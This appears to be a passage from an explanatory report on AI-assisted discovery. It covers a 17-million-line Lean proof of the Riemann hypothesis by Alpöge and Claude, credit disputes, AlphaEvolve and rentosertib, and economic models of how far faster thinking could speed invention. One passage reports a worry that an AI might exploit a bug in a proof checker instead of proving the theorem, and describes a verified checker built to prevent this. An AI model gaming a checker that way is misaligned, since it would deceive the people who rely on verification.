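A similar complaint concerns one of ten results that OpenAI announced in August. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 025* that the mathematicians Andreas Thom and Gabor Kun believe the result drew on their discussions with ChatGPT. Torres also quotes the mathematician Olga Holtz, who points out that Lean can verify that a proof is correct but not who deserves credit for it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) presents the main issue as whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished work.

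### A proof of 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859. The hypothesis is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. The same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that Navier–Stokes flows can blow up with no outside force, a stronger result than OpenAI's.

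Alpöge directed the Riemann work more closely than OpenAI's researchers directed their agents. He chose the problem, proposed combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to a similar situation in the full problem. Claude then supplied much of the technical argument and some key suggestions in areas where Alpöge says he has little expertise. The work took about six weeks.

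Alpöge published only the Lean version, which has about 17 million lines. Nobody could read a proof of that length in a reasonable time, so mathematicians relied on computers to check it. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

| Check | Problem it guards against |
|---|---|
| Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library | The statement might not say what Riemann meant |
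| Dozens of people compiled the code without errors | The published code might be broken or incomplete |
| Two separate tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement | The code might prove something else |
| Several independent programs checked the proof | One checker might have a bug |

The last check has become more important because AI is now good at finding bugs in proof checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an AI try this without being told to, but wrote a checker that has been mathematically proven never to accept a false proof.

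According to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), most of the checks had finished by the evening of the announcement, and one independent checker took less than half an hour. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day.

Understanding the proof is taking longer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to a 265-page explanation that Rubinstein is writing with AI. As of 22 November, the explanation still depended on 13 statements that it did not prove. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic released a Lean version of the proof that is about 76,000 lines long, less than 0.5% of the original length.

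The proof surprised most forecasters. According to Williams, Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and a panel of skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Alessandro Maria Masullo may also have been on the way to a proof. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo has a draft of more than 900 pages, written without AI, but considers it far from ready.

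### Who chooses the questions?

AI can now do most of the work of finding some important proofs, but people still choose nearly all the questions. The Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, for example, had been on lists of prize problems since 2000. AI does choose smaller questions while working on a proof, as Claude did when it suggested steps in the Riemann proof. Choosing such questions is different from opening up a new field, and none of these cases answers Ord's objection that AI has shown little ability to do that.

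AI has helped set records in the search for unusual elliptic curves, but a deeper question about them remains open. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, and its rank measures how plentiful its solutions in whole numbers and fractions are. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. The open question is whether ranks have any upper limit. Finding more record-breaking curves cannot settle it, because there will always be higher ranks left to look for.

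Some mathematicians also worry that AI solutions will make hard problems less useful, since these problems are valued partly because people have to invent new methods to solve them. Five days before OpenAI announced its proof, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. In September, according to Torres, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration calling AI companies' focus on benchmarks "severely misaligned" with the goals of the subject. The shortened Riemann proof is a modest reason for optimism, since AI may also help people understand what it finds.

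### From proofs to working technology

In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Williams thinks the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. Much depends on how long a test takes, since a computer can check a proof in hours but a new drug needs years of trials.

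A correct proof may also have no practical use. Real fluids consist of molecules, so their speed cannot become infinite, even if the equations imply that it can. Tao wrote that solving the Navier–Stokes problem would not radically change how people model the weather, and Plus Magazine reassured readers that planes would not fall out of the sky.

Results in cryptography are closer to practical use. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers reporting an internal Claude model's results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some codes meant to resist quantum computers. Three papers support the security of some lattice systems, and the fourth describes a new quantum attack on others. Lean could confirm the proofs, but people had to work out what they meant for codes in use. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack does not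 break the main American standards, but the panel expects the attack to improve.

AI has produced technology that is now in everyday use, for problems where a computer can test the proposed solutions. In May 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. People supply the first program and the test. One of its inventions, a rule for assigning jobs to computers, had been running in Google's data centres for over a year and saved 0.7% of the company's computing power on average. Another made one step in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. Google measured these small gains on working systems.

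A highly automated search in biology can still leave most of the work undone. Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does. A similar protein sequence is a clue to function, but researchers need laboratory experiments to find out whether the enzymes cut DNA, and further experiments to turn them into a tool.

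This discovery also led to a dispute over credit. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

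Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is one of the best-documented AI-assisted inventions to have reached patients. Scientists at Insilico Medicine chose to work on scarring diseases, and their AI ranked proteins that a drug might target. The scientists picked one called TNIK, and another AI system designed molecules to block it. People then made the molecules and tested them in cells, animals and healthy volunteers.

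In 2025, Zuojun Xu, Feng Ren and colleagues published a 71-patient trial in *Nature Medicine*. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while the 17 on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The 95% ranges, 11 to 186 millilitres for the drug and −116 to 76 for the placebo, overlap considerably, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial's main purpose was to test safety, and only a larger and longer one could show whether the drug works.

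## If thinking became cheap, what would still limit the pace of invention?

Experiments, clinical trials, factories and the time people need to change how they work would still limit the pace of invention. For example, AI designed the drug rentosertib, but designing it faster would not have shortened the 12 weeks that patients had to take it to test its effects over that period.

A simple formula shows how much such delays matter. Computer scientists call it Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl, who made the underlying argument about computers in 1967. If a share *s* of the work becomes *m* times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

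speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*m*).

Suppose a project takes 90 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting for experiments. If a machine thinks 1,000 times as fast as people, it finishes the thinking in about two hours, and the project takes just over 10 days instead of 100, which is about 9.9 times as fast. If the project instead took 50 days of thinking and 50 days of waiting, the same machine would make it about twice as fast.

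| Share of the work that speeds up | That share is 10 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

In the first project, replacing this machine with one that thinks a million times as fast as people would save only another two hours.

### Thirteen years to develop a drug

In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published typical durations for each stage of developing a drug:

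| Stage | Typical duration |
|---|---|
| Finding molecules that act on the chosen target | 1 year |
| Improving them until one looks like a usable drug | 3.5 years |
| Safety tests before human trials, including tests on animals | 1 year |
| Phase 1 trial, mainly for safety, in a small group of people | 1.5 years |
| Phase 2 trial, in up to a few hundred patients | 2.5 years |
| Phase 3 trial, often in thousands of patients | 2.5 years |
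| Regulators' review and launch | 1.5 years |

Developing a drug takes 13.5 years in total. If AI could do the first two stages instantly, a drug would still take nine years, so development would be only 1.5 times as fast. Even this overstates the gain, because the first two stages include making molecules and testing them in the laboratory, which would take time however fast the thinking was.

But the formula describes a single project, and a field can also produce more inventions by running more projects at once or having fewer fail. About 12% of drugs that enter human trials reach the market, by Paul and colleagues' figures. If AI chose candidates well enough that half succeeded, the same number of trials would produce about four times as many drugs, although each would take as long as before.

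Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that better drugs could shorten clinical trials. He accepts that bureaucracy slows trials, but thinks much of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls roughly with the square of the size of that benefit, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. Amodei gives the example of the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators approved in nine months.

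The vaccines were an unusually favourable case. Infections were so common that the trials produced results quickly, and governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Researchers cannot show in nine months that a treatment prevents dementia 20 years later, however well it works, unless they find an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

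Economists use "marginal returns to labour" for the extra output that one more worker brings. Amodei proposes asking the same about intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory that is waiting for its mice to grow old may gain little from more thinking. Amodei lists five things that could hold intelligence back:

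| Limit | Amodei's example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the physical world | Cells and animals develop at their own pace |
| Lack of data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them |
| Complexity | Tiny errors grow quickly in chaotic systems, so nobody can predict them far ahead |
| Human institutions | Laws, habits and fears have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight |
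| Physical law | Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum of energy |

Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses that they would speed up biology about tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten.

Amodei's main reason is that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. A few researchers make most of these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or large budgets. He also thinks many of the discoveries could have come earlier. He notes that biologists had known of CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could edit genes with it.

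The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. In the 1980s, biologists had noticed only some strange repeated sequences in bacterial DNA. It took an experiment, published in 2007, to show that the sequences help bacteria fight viruses. Smarter scientists might have run that experiment sooner, but they would still have needed to run it.

Amodei doubts that biology could make 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones and have to be done in order. He is more open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, although that rate would be at least as fast. These views are consistent if the main obstacle is a fixed delay, because any number of independent projects can go through the delay at the same time.

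In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a critic objects that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only a little smarter than the best humans for those five to ten years. Amodei does expect AI to keep improving itself, but thinks the improvements will matter less and less as other limits become more important. Whether he is right depends largely on how well extra thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

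### When one input can replace another

Amdahl's law assumes that more thinking cannot replace experiments at all. In practice, a chemist with a good simulation can skip some of them. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives a more general formula:

speed-up = (1 − *s* + *s*/*m*^*b*)^(−1/*b*).

Here *s* is a share of research spending instead of time, and the laboratory moves any money it saves to the remaining work. The number *b* describes how hard it is to replace one kind of work with another. If *b* is 1, replacement is impossible and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. If *b* is 0.5, a plentiful kind of work can partly make up for a scarce one.

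The table applies the formula to a field that spends a third of its research budget on equipment and materials and the rest on people, assuming AI becomes infinitely productive at the work it does.

| Work that becomes infinitely productive | Share of spending left | Speed-up if *b* = 1 | Speed-up if *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of what machines do now | 5/6 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| Everything machines do now | 2/3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
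| The same, plus a quarter of researchers' work | 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| The same, plus nine-tenths of researchers' work | 1/15 | 15 | 225 |

Benjamin Jones uses 0.5 as an illustration, not a measured value. In the last row, infinitely capable AI makes research either 15 or 225 times as fast, depending only on *b*, so a forecast that omits *b* is incomplete. In every row, the speed-up stays finite as long as people or ordinary machines still do some of the work.

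Charles Jones, whose growth model underlies the estimates of *r*, and Christopher Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They call the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links". A restaurant with infinitely fast cooks can still serve only as many meals as its waiters can carry. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily plentiful tasks can make up for scarce ones. If *σ* is below 1, total output stays finite even when the output of some tasks is unlimited.

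Software accounts for about 2% of American output. With *σ* at 0.5, making all of it infinitely productive would raise total output by only 2%. If AI instead became infinitely productive at work that makes up a third of output, roughly the share paid for thinking jobs, output would rise by less than a fifth with *σ* at 0.3, by half at 0.5, and to more than triple its current level at 0.75. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3. Their calculation leaves everything else unchanged, so it doesn't include what the replaced workers could produce in other jobs.

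They also simulate the future, letting automation speed up research as well as production. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. In this second simulation, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

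The historical data behind these simulations are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT how many tasks machines had taken over since 1950, a step they call heroic. With their preferred *σ*, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If automation proceeded at half the rate ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

Critics also think the last weak links could disappear sooner. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Charles Jones's fastest scenario. The 13% figure apparently comes from a later version of Jones's paper. The figures differ mainly because Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen earlier.

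Weak links also leave room for a very large one-off gain. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, make this point about economies in which law or customers' preferences reserve some work for people. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, with *σ* at 0.3, infinitely productive machines in 95% of tasks would multiply output by about 3.6, which would take about 65 years at 2% annual growth. Growth would eventually fall back to the rate at which people improve at the other 5%, but by then the economy would have changed enormously. Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can automate nearly all work, and warn against high confidence either way.

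### A century in a decade

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in ten years.

The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. Once AI systems together do as much research thinking as people, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI's contribution to research to keep growing between 5-fold and 25-fold a year. The lower figure assumes that the largest training runs have stopped growing and that AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. It combines a 2.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency with a yearly doubling of the computing power used to run the models.

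Making ten times the progress takes far more than ten times the effort, because ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade, as if the world's ten million or so researchers became six billion. If AI research effort grew 5-fold a year, it would reach that level in about four years. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment, which AI would reach in less than six years at that rate.

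That allowance for experiments is the weak step. If experiments and equipment make up a fifth of research spending and nothing can replace them, more thinking can't speed up research more than fivefold, and a century of progress takes at least 20 years. If *b* is 0.5, the limit is 25-fold, and a century of progress could take four years. Once research is near its limit, a 10-million-fold increase in thinking helps no more than a 10,000-fold one, so the dispute is mainly about how well thinking can replace experiments and equipment, not how fast AI grows.

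MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to expect that many physical experiments will be replaced. Simulations could replace them in fields such as materials science and the study of how drugs move through the body. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has already produced more than 200 million predictions, which they say would have taken millions of researcher-years by experiment. This is a strong example, but AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over about 50 years. Many fields have no comparable dataset, and building one would require experiments.

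AI could also waste fewer experiments. If experiments were scarce and thinking abundant, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of research to choosing the best experiments and studying their results in detail. The failure rate of drugs suggests there is a lot to gain. But some experiments fail because nobody has the information to predict the result, and thinking more about the same information cannot always help.

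AI could direct people to run more experiments in parallel, and robots could later take over the laboratory work. Robots can run experiments all night, but they do not make cells divide faster. The robots also have to be built, so MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robot production to grow gradually at first. They think growth could become very fast once robots can build more robots and the factories that make them, with industrial output doubling every few years or even months.

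They also reply that slow fields need not hold back the average. Even with no progress in medicine or particle physics, they argue, enough progress in mathematics, computing and simulation-heavy biology could add up to a century's worth. Adding up progress this way requires weighting the fields, just as an overall intelligence score requires weighting different abilities. If mathematics moves 100 times as fast as before and medicine doesn't speed up at all, the two together average 50.5 times their old pace with equal weights, but only about twice their old pace if mathematics has a weight of 1%. "A century in a decade" is therefore much less clear for technology as a whole than for a single measure, such as the cost of solar power.

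### Electric motors and driverless cars

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect the effects of AI to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, they distinguish between better AI methods, products that use those methods, and people's adoption of the products. Methods can improve quickly while product development and adoption remain slow.

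Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners benefited little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around production lines, trained workers differently and gave them more freedom to make decisions.

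Safety slows adoption too. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, reached superhuman skill at chess within hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took them more than two decades because a car that makes a mistake can kill someone. They are now an ordinary service in some cities, but regulators still decide which companies can run them. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Cruise introduced its cars more aggressively than its rival Waymo and had a worse safety record. They think losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind.

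This argument is stronger for adopting inventions than for creating them. Engineers could design a century's worth of machines in a decade even if companies took 50 years to install them. In medicine, though, testing on people is part of inventing a treatment, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that societies will not and should not let AI developers rapidly increase such experiments. The speed of adoption also varies. Amodei points out that doctors generally use new treatments once regulators approve them, and an AI agent that works with a company's existing software may require less rebuilding than electric motors did.

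Narayanan and Kapoor have since worked on one of the obstacles they described. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which they co-wrote with others, proposes measuring an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. An agent that gets 95% of tasks right is accurate, but a hospital could not leave it unsupervised without knowing which 5% it would get wrong.

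Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett disagree with MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly about the order of events. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they estimate that formal research and development accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in American output per hour since 1988. Companies and governments spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs, and that this could eventually make the economy grow at least ten times as fast.

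The figure of a fifth probably understates what research contributes. Erdil and Barnett attribute about half of the growth to companies giving each worker more equipment. In standard growth theory, each addition of equipment raises output by less than the one before unless technology improves, so much of that half also depends on invention.

Erdil and Barnett's point about what researchers do at work is more convincing. Of the 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists, they judged that reasoning alone was enough for only six, and for only one of the five most important. The others involve handling samples, using microscopes or directing studies. An AI that could do the whole job could presumably do most other jobs too, so they expect widespread automation before any great acceleration in science. However, mathematics and much software research involve almost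 no physical work, so these fields could speed up first.

### Ten times the thinking

A machine with ten times as much of any input will not necessarily produce ten times as many inventions. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summer 2026), Charles Jones notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive.

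The right multiple also differs by field. If thinking became ten times as fast but could not replace anything else, a field that spends 95% of its time on thinking would move 6.9 times as fast, but one that spends a third would move only 1.4 times as fast. Benjamin Jones expects large gains in pure mathematics and software design, but possibly only modest ones in drug development and particle physics, even with superintelligence. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, find differences within fields too. AI tools such as AlphaFold already help a great deal with design, but it is harder to see how much they help with finding good questions.

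A single multiple for all of science would hide these differences. Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, suggest choosing one technology at a time, specifying what AI and equipment are available, and estimating how long the work would take. Their subtitle mentions a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around a star, but the method would work equally well for a cancer drug or a new chip. It would give an answer in years, without requiring an estimate of how many times smarter than a person the AI is. Denain and Ho complain that almost nobody is making such estimates of how long the work would take.
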